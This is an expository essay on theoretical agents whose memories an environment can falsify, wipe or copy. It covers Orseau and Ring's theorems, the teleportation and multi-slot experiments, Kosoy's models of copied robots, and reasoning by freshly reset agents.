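The first agent tries to predict its next observation. One environment always shows it 0, and another always shows it 1. In either one, the agent soon makes perfect predictions, and Orseau and Ring argue that from some step $T$ onwards its actions follow a computable pattern. A third environment can then store the agent's first $T$ actions in each of the other two, along with the rule for its later actions. This environment shows the agent 0 until step $T$. At the next step, it gives the agent a memory of having seen only 1 since the beginning,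 and at the step after that, a memory of having seen only 0. It keeps alternating between the two forever. Each memory has the right length and contains the right actions, so the agent can't detect the tampering from the clock or from its knowledge of its own policy. The argument doesn't require a way to find $T$, since the claim is only that such an environment exists.

An agent that seeks reward, such as AIXI, can be deceived in the same way. In some environments it eventually stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. One could make it explore more, but to do well it would still have to spend an ever larger share of its time exploiting what it had learned. If a program could predict when the agent would be exploiting, the environment could tamper with its memory only at those times.

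The third agent seeks knowledge, so it prefers observations to which it gave a low probability, because they eliminate more hypotheses. No program can always predict its actions. If one could, there could be two environments that responded identically to the predicted actions but differently to all others. The agent would never take an action that told them apart, so it would never learn which one it was in. But Orseau had already proved that this kind of agent eventually learns its environment. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can alter the agent's memory only finitely many times without leaving an inconsistency.

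They caution that the environment might be able to turn a genuine history into a consistent false one without predicting anything, by mechanically changing the symbols. Swapping every 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same and the swap would change it. But they haven't shown that every such transformation fails.

The argument seems to have another gap. It shows that no program can predict the agent *all* the time, but changing the latest part of the agent's memory may take only one correct prediction. If there were infinitely many recognizable moments at which the agent's action was predictable, the environment could tamper only at those moments, as it does with the reward-seeker.

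The knowledge-seeker's advantage also depends on its being incomputable. Any buildable machine with a deterministic policy runs a program. An environment containing a copy of that program could work out what the machine would do after any history and fill in the right actions, so curiosity alone would not protect the machine.

A curious agent can also mistake noise for information. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that his 2011 knowledge-seeker has this problem and works only in deterministic environments. It might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a later version that avoids the problem by valuing what an observation reveals about the environment instead of how surprising it is. Both versions learn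 to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

### Keeping something out of reach

An agent might try to encrypt its memory. Orseau and Ring reply that this could work, at best, in environments where the agent can write to its own memory. It can't do so in the two simple environments above, because the environment determines what every entry contains.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers the situation hopeless as described but thinks it more realistic to assume that the agent has a small secure memory as well as a large vulnerable one. The agent could keep a secret key in the secure memory and use it to compute a short authentication code for whatever it stored in the vulnerable one. Anyone who changed the contents without knowing the key could not produce a matching code. Hibbard adds that an agent with almost any goal would then have a reason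 to protect its secure memory.

The codes alone wouldn't stop someone from restoring an old memory together with its old code, since both would be genuine. The agent would also need a secure counter or the trustworthy clock. It would then be much better off than in Orseau and Ring's model, but only because the environment would no longer control everything the agent remembers.

A second record can help even if it isn't secure. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal test of a language-model agent that keeps notes in a memory store and can clear its conversation history when the history gets too long. The researchers altered some notes by hand during tasks that the agent had otherwise completed successfully. When they changed its plan just after it had written it down, the agent carried out the false plan without objection. When they changed a note partway through a task, it often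 noticed. But when they changed a fact it had recorded before clearing its history, it never recovered, because the evidence against the false note was gone. The test gives no detection rates, so the reliability of the checking is unknown, but it shows that Orseau and Ring's problem can arise in a practical system whose designers treat one memory store as authoritative.

### An environment that rewards randomness

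AIXI is deterministic, so it always does the same thing when its memory is in the same state. Orseau and Ring's third theorem is that in some environments every deterministic agent does badly, while an agent that acts at random does well.

After each of the agent's first two actions, the environment gives it the same memory, $o_0$, and no reward. The environment keeps its own record of the second action, $a_2$. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes any action other than $a_2$. If the agent repeats $a_2$, the agent gets no reward and again has only the memory $o_0$.

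A deterministic agent chose $a_2$ when its memory was $o_0$. At the third step its memory is $o_0$ again, so it chooses $a_2$ again, gets a reward of 0 and returns to the same state. This repeats forever. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes pick another action and get a reward.

Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and Hibbard repeats the figure. But under the rule they state, the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$, the probability that a random action differs from $a_2$. The two expressions are equal when there are two actions, but with ten the average reward is 0.9 per step rather than 0.1. The smaller figure would be correct if the environment rewarded only one particular alternative to $a_2$. The theorem holds in either case, because the deterministic agent receives no reward.

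The randomness must be genuine, because a pseudorandom number generator starts from a stored value and will produce the same number each time the environment restores the same memory. The agent needs randomness only because it doesn't know the time. With a trustworthy clock, it could choose one action at step 2 and another at every later step, and earn 1 each time. The absent-minded driver's best plan is random for a similar reason.

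The result doesn't depend on malice either. Orseau and Ring note that it resembles earlier results about agents that can't fully observe their situation. They cite *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which allowed random policies for such agents. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a small example in which nobody has tampered with the agent's memory, but the agent moves among three states that look identical to it. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and the other always gives −0.5. Among policies that don't change over time, the best takes the second action about 39% of the time.

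Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player always loses if his opponent can predict him, but wins half the time if he chooses at random. A predictable player of matching pennies could learn from his defeats and change his habits, but the agent in Orseau and Ring's environment can't remember having lost.

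However, if an agent acts randomly and might have taken any action, it can't prove that a memory is false by finding an action it wouldn't have taken. It can only notice that its recorded behaviour is improbable. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could check its history.

### An agent that doubts its memory

So far the agents have trusted their memories. The last part of the paper considers an agent that knows its environment can rewrite its memory in any way. Like the traveller in Shangri-La, it has to allow for the possibility that its memories have been replaced, but it knows much less than she does, because it can't be sure what it has done or how many steps it has taken. It has only its present memory state, $m$, and wants to know which environment is likely to have produced it.

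Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that only observes. One could give each memory a prior probability of about $2^{-K(m)}$, where $K(m)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $m$. If no memory's code forms the beginning of another's, these probabilities add up to at most 1. But this measures only how simple a memory is, and the agent needs to know how probable the memory is in each environment. If an environment could produce the same memory at several different times, the agent must decide how to count them. For deterministic environments, Orseau and Ring propose

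$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t$$

where $w_q$ is the prior probability of environment $q$, and $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$. Each step has a weight $\gamma_t$, and $\Gamma$ is the total of the weights. In effect, the formula gives the probability of finding $m$ if one first picks an environment from the prior and then picks a moment, with probability $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ for step $t$. The agent's credence in an environment is that environment's share of the sum.

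The weights must shrink over time, because infinitely many steps with the same positive weight would have an infinite total. Suppose that step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. An environment that always produces the same memory $m$ gives it probability 1. One that produces every possible memory exactly once, and reaches $m$ at step 10, gives it probability 1/1,024. If the two environments were initially equally probable, an agent with memory $m$ should favour the first by 1,024 to 1.

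The choice of weights affects more than convergence. One can see this by applying the formula to Sleeping Beauty, whose memory on waking occurs once after heads and twice after tails. If Monday and Tuesday have weights $\gamma_M$ and $\gamma_T$, and Tuesday counts as a step even if she sleeps through it, her credence in heads is

$$\frac{\gamma_M}{2\gamma_M + \gamma_T}$$

With equal weights, Beauty's answer is 1/3, the thirder's answer. If Tuesday has half the weight of Monday, it is 2/5. Orseau and Ring mention that one could avoid weights by counting only the first time an environment produces a memory, which would make her answer 1/2. They doubt this would reflect the probability of a memory in general, but they don't give a decisive reason against it.

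Orseau and Ring also take $\gamma_t$ from the agent's horizon, which determines how much it values utility at different times. This is a strange source for a belief about the past, because two agents with the same memory and the same prior over environments would disagree about how long they had probably existed just because one was more patient. They say other weights are possible, and suggest $2^{-K(t)}$ as the closest possible to treating all times equally.

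If the agent also acts, what it should do now depends on what it will do next. But at the next step it won't remember this one, so it will have to consider every past that might have led to its memory, and what it would have done in each. Those past choices depended in turn on what it expected to do later. AIXI avoids this circularity because it knows its past.

Orseau and Ring break the circle by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally probable. Let $N_q(t, m)$ be the number of sequences of $t$ actions after which environment $q$ produces memory $m$. There are $|A|^t$ sequences of that length, so the formula becomes

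$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\,\frac{N_q(t,m)}{|A|^t}$$

Suppose the agent can choose 0 or 1 and finds that its memory is a string of twenty 1s. A "copycat" environment, which records the agent's actions, would produce this memory at step 20 only if the agent had chosen 1 every time, which is one of 1,048,576 possible sequences. An environment that adds a 1 at every step whatever the agent does would always produce it at step 20. A static environment that contains only this string would produce it at every step. Unless its prior strongly favours the copycat, the agent should conclude that it probably didn't write the string.

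If the string has no pattern, the comparison is closer. A program for the static environment must then contain all twenty digits, which reduces its prior probability by a factor of roughly $2^{20}$. The copycat's probability falls by a similar factor because the agent would have to have chosen exactly those digits. It falls again because the string could appear only at step 20, but this second reduction is small with weights of $2^{-K(t)}$.

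Treating past actions as random ignores what the agent may know about its own policy. If its policy is always to choose 1, the copycat environment is certain to produce twenty 1s at step 20, yet the formula gives this a probability of about one in a million. The absent-minded driver planned to drive on with probability 2/3, and he used that figure to calculate a credence of 3/5 that he was at the first exit. If he had treated his past choice as an even chance and weighted the two exits equally as moments, his credence would have been 2/3 whatever his plan was. Orseau and Ring's rule gives the agent a starting point, but it doesn't explain why the agent should ignore its own policy when estimating what it has done.

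They say this probability could be used to define the optimal policy with equations like AIXI's, but they don't write those equations down or prove that such an agent would learn. Müller gives a guarantee for an ideal predictor that keeps the whole sequence of its observations. If a computable process generates the observations, the predictions almost surely approach the true probabilities. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) considers an observer who must predict from her momentary state alone. Prediction can fail if she might return to an earlier state, as in the paper's example of Sleeping Beauty. An agent faces the same problem if the environment can reset its memory.

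Orseau and Ring end by suggesting that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign probabilities to memories. The difficulty with the weights supports this suggestion, since the formula gives the thirder's answer, the halfer's answer or something in between, depending on how one counts moments.

### What the model leaves out

The environment in this model can falsify the agent's memories but can't change how it reasons. The test in the first theorem depends on this, because the agent checks its recorded actions against its present policy. If something had also rewritten the policy, an action that conflicts with it might be one the agent took before the change, and a false action might match it. Orseau and Ring list this among their open questions.

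In the companion paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring let the environment change the agent's program too. They show that no reward-seeking agent can then do as well as every other in all environments, since for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all others 1. In their most general model, the environment also does the agent's computing, and the agent is at first just a block of digits that the environment acts on. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau argues in the interview with MIRI that a realistic framework may be hard to work with, but that the difficulty comes from the real world. This defends the framework's realism but doesn't help anyone calculate what an agent in it should believe.

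The agents in the memory paper are also more powerful than any environment they face, an advantage they might not have in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so it can't treat itself as part of the world or consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to environments with other agents of the same kind. In such an environment, whoever was altering the knowledge-seeker's memory might be able to predict the knowledge-seeker, so the argument that it is safe from endless deception would no longer apply as it stands.

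## Teleported, copied and deleted machine agents

Orseau and Ring's agent always has exactly one future, even if it loses its past. Software on a robot may have several futures, because someone can copy it to a second robot and leave both running. An agent that wants as much reward as possible then needs some way to decide which later rewards count as its own. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) proposes to investigate this with experiments that offer a rational agent a reward for an action with some further consequence, such as moving its software to another body. If the agent refuses, Orseau infers that it doesn't treat whoever would collect the reward as itself, and therefore that the consequence doesn't preserve its identity.

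Engineers can already move a running program between two identical robots, though nobody can teleport a human yet. One can also prove what an ideal machine would choose.

### Agents in slots

A slot holds an agent's program and runs it, roughly like a robot's body. The process starts with one agent, in slot 1. At each step, every agent acts. The environment then copies agents to other slots or deletes them, and gives each remaining agent an observation. An agent remembers its own actions and observations but can't see its slot number or the copying.

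Orseau doesn't let the agents affect one another. If they could, each would need hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself. This was an unsolved problem at the time, and it is the subject of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

If the environment copies an agent and shows both copies the same thing, neither can tell which slot it is in. To get the probability of being in a given slot, Orseau's rule divides the chance that the slot contains an agent with exactly this history by the sum of those chances for all slots. If both copies are certain to exist, each slot gets 1/2, as Elga would say. If a fair coin decides whether there is a second copy, the chances for slots 1 and 2 are 1 and 1/2, so an agent should give slot 2 a probability of $\frac{1/2}{1 + 1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$. A thirder gives Beauty's Tuesday waking the same probability. Orseau assumes this rule without arguing for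 it.

The agent's future is harder to identify. The usual formula for an ideal agent adds up its future rewards, and there are many well-defined ways to extend it to agents with copies. An agent could count the rewards of its first copy only, or of every agent with the same memory. It could even count the rewards in slot 2 at the first step, slot 3 at the second, slot 5 at the third and so on through the prime numbers.

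Orseau focuses on two definitions. A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its direct copies equally, and a slot-centred agent counts only the rewards in one slot. One version of the slot-centred agent always values the same slot, as someone might care only about the balance of one bank account. A second version estimates which slot it occupies and then values that one.

The second version has to plan for a time when it won't know which slot it is in. Suppose it knows that it is in slot 1 and that the environment is about to copy it into slots 1 and 2, with the same observation in each. It now cares only about slot 1. But its successor there won't know which slot it is in, so it will act for the benefit of both. The agent must base its plans on what that successor will do, not on what it would do if it still knew its slot.

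The copy-centred agent can't give every copy full weight, because the sum of the weights could be infinite. If the copies doubled at every step and a reward one step later counted 0.9 times as much, the total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. Orseau therefore divides the weight equally among the copies, and admits that this choice is arbitrary. The division also gives an odd result when chance decides the number of copies. In the coin example, his formula gives slots 1 and 2 weights of 2/3 and 1/3, then multiplies each by the probability that the copy exists. The total is $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$, so an agent values a reward of 6 at 5, although every resulting robot is certain to get it. The teleportation experiments avoid this problem because they involve no chance.

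Orseau gives two interpretations of equal weights. The agent may care about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. It makes the same choices under both interpretations, so his experiments can't distinguish between them. Adlam's view that self-locating credence is a measure of concern would explain why the choices are the same.

### Cutting and pasting

In the first experiment of *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), the agent chooses at each step between staying where it is, for a reward of $R'$, and moving to the next slot, for a reward of $R$. Its program leaves the old slot as it arrives in the new one, so only one agent ever exists.

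The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R > R'$. It will have the same choices in the new slot as in the old, so only the immediate reward makes a difference. The slot-centred agent never moves if $R'$ is above 0, however large $R$ is. Moving would leave its old slot empty and earning nothing, and it doesn't count what the robot earns in the new slot.

### Copying first and deleting later

In the second experiment, if the agent chooses to teleport, the environment copies it to the next slot and deletes the original one step later. The copy gets $R$ and the original gets 0. If the agent stays still, it gets $R'$.

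Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now. An agent that always stays can expect $R' + \gamma R' + \gamma^2 R' + \cdots = R'/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be the value of always teleporting. The copy-centred agent gives half its weight to a robot that gets $R$ and can then teleport again, and the other half to a robot that gets nothing and has no future. Therefore

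$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

The rewards on offer don't depend on earlier choices, so the best policy is either always to teleport or never to. The agent teleports if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The reward must be more than 11 times $R'$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and more than 101 times $R'$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A single teleportation shows where the figure of 11 comes from. Suppose $R'$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that staying forever is worth 10. If the agent teleports once and then stays put, the surviving copy gets $R$ now and a future worth 9, but counts for only half. The agent gains if $\frac{1}{2}(R + 9) > 10$, that is, if $R > 11$. Most of that threshold compensates for the lost future of the other copy. If both copies received $R$ before the deletion, the threshold would still be 5.5.

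Both experiments end with one robot in the new slot. If $R$ is twice $R'$, the copy-centred agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second, because the second creates a robot that exists for only one step. Shortening the overlap wouldn't change the second decision, since the agent would still count half its future as lost.

This complicates Orseau's method. The copy-centred agent refuses a reward of five times $R'$, yet it regards both copies as its own future, so a refusal doesn't by itself prove that the agent fails to identify with whoever gets the reward. An experimenter would have to raise the offer until the agent accepted. If it gives the surviving copy a weight of $w$ and the doomed one $1-w$, the same calculation gives a threshold of

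$$R > R'\,\frac{1-\gamma w}{w(1-\gamma)}$$

The slot-centred agent has $w = 0$ and never accepts. A threshold of 11 could come from an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 1/2$, but also from a more patient one with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w \approx 0.91$, so the experimenter would need to measure the agent's patience separately, using choices that involve no copying. Even then, he would mostly recover the definition of the agent's future that its designer built into it, whether copy-centred or slot-centred. Agents that have to learn about their environment are more informative.

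### Why AIXI expects to survive

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, has no concept of a slot because each of its hypotheses predicts a single sequence of observations and rewards. With enough suitable experience, it will teleport in either experiment if $R$ exceeds $R'$ by any margin.

| Agent | Teleports by cut and paste | Teleports by copying and delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | If $R > R'$ | If $R > R'(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ |
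| Slot-centred | Never | Never |
| AIXI, after enough experience | If $R > R'$ | If $R > R'$ |

Suppose AIXI has teleported ten times in the second experiment. One robot survives and remembers ten payments of $R$. The environment has deleted ten others, or is about to delete the last of them. Each of those ten received a 0 after its final teleportation, which was evidence against its hypothesis, but was deleted before it could choose whether to teleport again. So any robot that faces the choice has been paid after every previous teleportation. Wigner had a similar problem when he could hear only from the surviving copy of Freya.

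The survivor's memories are all true, and its prediction fits all of them. But each new teleportation makes the prediction come true for one robot and fail for another. Orseau suggests that this may be an anthropic bias, an error that arises because only certain observers exist to make the observation. More experience of the same kind can't correct it, because the survivors never remember a failure.

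One could give the agent a copy-centred or slot-centred definition of its future and let it learn the rest. Orseau expects, but doesn't prove, that such agents would behave like AIXI if they consider every computable environment, since a hypothesis without copies explains their records equally well. He proves that a copy-centred learner adopts the threshold above if its hypotheses include only copy-and-delete experiments. It then knows from the start that teleporting creates a copy that will be deleted.

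### The red and blue rooms

With the same restricted hypotheses, the slot-centred learner may keep doing whatever someone has made it do. It plans only for slot 1, as if it had always been there. Its hypotheses agree on the three possible outcomes, which are staying, being the doomed copy and being the paid copy, but differ on which slot goes with each.

Suppose an experimenter has always made the agent teleport. In the environments the agent still takes into account, the paid copy remains in slot 1, so teleporting again seems safe, while staying, which it has never tried, might put it in a different slot. If the experimenter has never let it teleport, the same reasoning favours staying. Orseau proves that when $R = R'$, the agent will follow the imposed policy for ever if the training lasts long enough. In the real experiment, each teleportation moves the paid copy to the next slot, so after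 ten it is in slot 11 but still plans as if it had never left slot 1. The proof covers only equal rewards, so it doesn't establish how large a reward would make the agent abandon the policy.

Orseau uses a story in the slides to ask whether people might reason in the same way. A man goes to sleep in a grey room, where an automatic process duplicates him and moves the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red one. When they wake, the man in the blue room gets $100,000 and the man in the red room dies painlessly. Should he agree? Now suppose that someone has already forced him to do this on 1,000 nights without payment, and that he has woken in the blue room every time. Does that make the offer more attractive? Finally, he hears that tonight the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one.

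Whoever is alive after 1,000 nights will remember 1,000 blue rooms, so the record seems to be poor evidence that he will survive another night. He could object that if he had an even chance of being either copy each night, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that *he* is still here. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether there was ever a separate fact about which copy he would become. If there wasn't, his record shows only that the process always left one survivor, which he knew in advance.

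Once the sides change, his choice depends on what he thinks he has learned. He should refuse if he has learned that he always becomes the left copy, but he can accept if he has learned that he always wakes in a blue room. His 1,000 nights fit both conclusions equally well, because the left copy has always woken in a blue room. The slot-centred learner has the same problem, because its memory would be the same whether it stayed in its slot or repeatedly left it.

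Orseau describes the learner's identity as a product of habit. Present-day language models, which people can also copy and edit, offer a loose parallel. *The Artificial Self* reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, but that different models favor different ones, and that expectations about identity can influence a model even through an unrelated conversation. These preferences don't show what a model would give up for the sake of a copy, which is what Orseau's thresholds measure.

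### When the number of robots changes

The slots can also hold a population that grows without limit. In what Orseau calls the universal environment, every agent splits in two at each step, and one copy sees 0 and the other sees 1. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 agents, and each possible sequence of 20 binary digits is in the memory of exactly one of them.

Suppose an agent remembers twenty 0s and wonders whether it is in the universal environment or is a single agent watching a fair coin. The coin would produce that record with a probability of one in 1,048,576. In the universal environment, *somebody* is certain to have the record. If that is what matters, as on Meacham's rule, no sequence of digits can count against the universal environment. If the proportion of agents who have the record matters instead, the two hypotheses fit it equally well. The universal environment doesn't help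 the agent choose an action in either case, because the observations there are the same whatever the agent does.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, considers a population of robots that all learn from reward and follow the same policy, and asks what a robot picked at random will remember. If ten copies of a robot appear whenever it makes a certain observation, that observation will be far more common in the robots' memories than in the physical process that produces it. Kosoy proposes this model as the basis for an answer to the Anthropic Trilemma, Yudkowsky's puzzle about a lottery player who makes copies of himself if he wins.

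Her simplest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and the robots have no choices to make. A robot in $s_0$ moves to $s_1$, and a robot in $s_1$ becomes two robots, one in each state. A single robot starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ at the first transition, and splits at the second. The table shows how many robots at each later step remember the second transition as leading to $s_1$.

| Step | Robots | Those who remember the second transition leading to $s_1$ | Share |
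|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |

The share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 between steps 2 and 3 because only the robot in $s_1$ has split again. The transition is already in the past, and no robot has forgotten anything. An ordinary hypothesis, of the kind AIXI uses, gives each sequence of observations one fixed probability. It can't give $s_0 s_1 s_1$ a probability of both 1/2 and 2/3, so no such hypothesis describes a random robot correctly at both steps.

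A participant in the discussion objected that one can treat each robot's memory as part of its state and calculate the distribution at every step. Kosoy replied that the robots already remember everything. That calculation describes the population from outside, but she wants a hypothesis that a typical robot could learn from its own history.

Kosoy first thought that this example might not have one, but later corrected herself, because the share settles at about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. In the long run, a robot in $s_1$ has about 1.618 times as many descendants as a robot in $s_0$, so an ordinary hypothesis that gives the two successors of a robot in $s_1$ probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382 fits late populations. She shows that a similar hypothesis exists whenever there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and no choice of action.

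### Probabilities that depend on later choices

The problem is much harder when the robots can choose between actions, as in Kosoy's second example, where they have three. Action $c$ puts a robot in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with probability 1/2 each. Action $a$ duplicates robots in $s_0$ and leaves those in $s_1$ alone, and action $b$ does the reverse.

Suppose 100 robots take action $c$ and 50 end up in each state. If they all then take action $a$, there will be 100 robots in $s_0$ and 50 in $s_1$, so two thirds of them will remember that $c$ led to $s_0$. If they take action $b$ instead, only a third will. The probability that robots learn for $c$ leading to $s_0$ therefore depends on which action they take next. It is 2/3 if they alternate $c$ and $a$, and 1/3 if they alternate $c$ and $b$.

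No influence travels backwards in time. A robot that checked its state straight after $c$ would find $s_0$ half the time, whatever it was about to do. The figures of 2/3 and 1/3 describe what later robots remember, which may not be what a person wants to know when she asks what will happen to her. Bostrom's advice to the lottery player, which changes once the copies merge, raises the same difficulty.

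Kosoy's measure of success also uses the later population. Suppose landing in $s_0$ earns 1 and landing in $s_1$ earns 0. The average is 0.5 among the 100 robots and about 0.67 among the 150 after action $a$. It rises without any extra wins, because more robots remember winning. Anyone who doubts the lottery player's method will have the same doubts about this measure.

### Planning for the worst case

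Kosoy's remedy uses infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework she developed with Alex Appel. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she discusses it as a way to handle environments that are too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe, or that can predict what the agent will do. A hypothesis in this framework is a set of possible environments with no probabilities assigned to them. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the environment.

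Murphy lets the agent's policy affect its environment, but he must not be free to pick an environment that has predicted the policy wrongly. The "Nirvana trick" prevents this by giving the agent an extremely high reward if it ever acts differently from the prediction. Murphy would regret a choice that led to that reward, so he picks only environments that predict the policy accurately.

For the robots, Kosoy has Murphy choose a step $n$ and guess their policy up to that step. Murphy simulates the population until then, picks one robot's history at random and makes the agent live through it. The agent gets the maximum reward if it departs from the guessed policy. It also gets the maximum reward at every step after $n$, which gives Murphy a reason not to choose an early step. In the two-state example, Murphy can choose step 2, where the share is 1/2, or step 3, where it is 2/3. A single hypothesis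 of this kind is therefore compatible with what the average robot remembers at any step.

The population figures are simple arithmetic, but much of the rest is conjecture. Kosoy assumes that the robots can learn the hypothesis. If they can, the average robot in a late population should do nearly as well as the hypothesis guarantees. She thinks the guarantee equals the best average any policy could achieve, but says that this still needs checking. She is only fairly confident that ordinary Bayesian learners can't learn such environments.

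Kosoy claims that it shouldn't matter how one counts the robots. One could count each robot once, or divide a robot's weight among its copies, and she expects the same results for any fixed method. Robots that are typical under one method remember different frequencies from robots that are typical under another, so each kind would learn what suits its own method. She compares the methods to frames of reference in physics and thinks an agent can be rational in all of them at once. If she is right, a learning agent could act well without first settling the dispute between halfers and thirders.

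But this claim is about long histories, and Dr Evil faces a single duplication, with no time to learn from many. If he assigned no probabilities to which man he was and planned for the worst, he would surrender, because only the duplicate faces torture. He would do so even if others estimated that he was very unlikely to be the duplicate.

Kosoy introduces her robots as machines whose memories the environment can partly delete, but in the simple model every robot remembers its whole history. When asked how the model could represent memory wiping, she answered that it doesn't, and that a larger model would be needed. In that larger model, each robot's policy would depend on its present memory state, like the absent-minded driver's, rather than on all its past observations. A second, more detailed description would represent the physical world, with a rule for determining which agents exist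 in each physical state and what each remembers. This would allow for agents that don't fully trust their memories, but Kosoy only outlines it and gives no theorem about what such agents could learn.

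## A fresh agent in a previous agent's environment

Suppose someone deletes everything a kitchen robot has learned since its first day but leaves its program and the rest of the kitchen unchanged. The robot starts again with an empty memory in a room it has already rearranged. Unlike the agent in Orseau and Ring's model, it can't be misled by false memories, because it has no memories at all. But it also has no record that anyone worked there before.

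### The reset robot and the new one

From then on, the robot will behave exactly like a newly built robot with the same program that someone puts in the kitchen as it now stands. This follows from the definition of a policy. Let $h$ be everything that happened before the wipe, and let $g_{<i}$ be what has happened since, up to step $i$. Let $\pi(a \mid m)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ when the memory is $m$, and let $\nu(o \mid \cdot)$ be the probability of observation $o$ given everything that has happened in the kitchen. The probability of a particular sequence of $n$ actions and observations after the wipe is

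$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid g_{<i})\;\nu(o_i \mid h\,g_{<i}\,a_i)$$

Nobody has reset the kitchen, so $h$ still affects what the robot sees there. But $h$ no longer affects what the robot chooses. A new robot also starts with an empty memory in a kitchen that $h$ has shaped, so its formula is the same, term by term. If nobody had wiped the old robot's memory, its choices would have probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid h\,g_{<i})$.

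The wipe has to remove everything inside the robot that affects its actions and that a new robot would lack. This includes anything it has learned, the reading of any internal clock and the stored value of any pseudorandom number generator. A worn gripper counts as part of the kitchen, so the new robot would need an equally worn one. Human amnesiacs don't meet this condition. For example, Perry's Lingens has forgotten who he is, but he still knows how to read the books in the Stanford library.

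The two robots will also have the same beliefs if they condition the same prior on the same memories. The old robot's years in the kitchen can help it now only through what it left there.

### What a fresh agent should expect

An empty memory is no evidence that an agent is the first, since every fresh agent has one. What it finds around it can be evidence. Suppose the robot opens a drawer and finds the spoons sorted by weight. Hardly any person would do this, but its own program would. Suppose its prior credence that a robot like itself has worked there is 1/100, that such a robot would have reached this drawer half the time, and that spoons otherwise end up in this order one time in 10,000. Its credence in a predecessor should then be

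$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.98$$

If the spoons are in a jumble, its credence should fall only to about 1/200, because a predecessor might not have got that far.

The robot can also use its own program to infer what its predecessor did, if both run the same program and started with an empty memory. Provided the first action doesn't depend on what the robot sees, a deterministic program makes both robots begin in the same way, and a random program gives each possible first action the same probability for both. After that, their behaviour may diverge. A robot that starts by going to a shelf for a battery may find the shelf empty because its predecessor already took the battery. The two robots then have different memories, so the newcomer can be less sure what its predecessor did next.

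A prior can allow for predecessors without mentioning them. Suppose one of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that describes the kitchen from the beginning. Then another is a longer program that contains $h$ and describes the kitchen from the wipe onwards. With one binary action and one binary observation per step, writing out a history of 1,000 steps may take 2,000 digits. But if the kitchen is deterministic and the predecessor followed a 300-digit program, the hypothesis can instead include that program and an instruction to run it for 1,000 steps first. This adds only about 320 digits, so the hypothesis starts with a far higher weight than if the history were written out.

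AIXI is not computable, so it can't use this shortcut for a predecessor exactly like itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents predict both their own actions and their observations, using hypotheses that describe the agent and its surroundings together. Another agent with the same program then adds little to the length of a hypothesis, whereas an unrelated agent adds the length of its whole program. The paper applies this to agents that exist at the same time, such as AI systems built from the same model, but the reasoning should also work for an agent that came earlier. A fresh agent with such a prior would find a predecessor like itself more plausible than an equally complicated stranger, though having no predecessor would be simpler still.

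### The hidden lever

These inferences can affect what the agent should do. Suppose a room contains a lever that adds 1 to the agent's payoff the first time anyone pulls it and subtracts 1 the second time. The agent has one chance to pull it, then someone wipes the agent's memory and the fresh agent has one chance too. The agent knows that exactly one reset occurs, but it doesn't know which side of the reset it is on and can't see whether anyone has pulled the lever. Both occasions certainly occur, so the agent can give each a credence of 1/2 without settling the dispute about counting awakenings.

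If exactly one of the two agents pulls, the total reward is 1. If neither pulls, or both do, it is 0. A policy of pulling with probability $p$ therefore has an expected total of

$$2p(1-p)$$

Always pulling and never pulling both give 0. The best policy is to pull with probability 1/2, which gives 0.5 in expectation. As with the absent-minded driver, this works only if the agent makes a fresh random draw each time.

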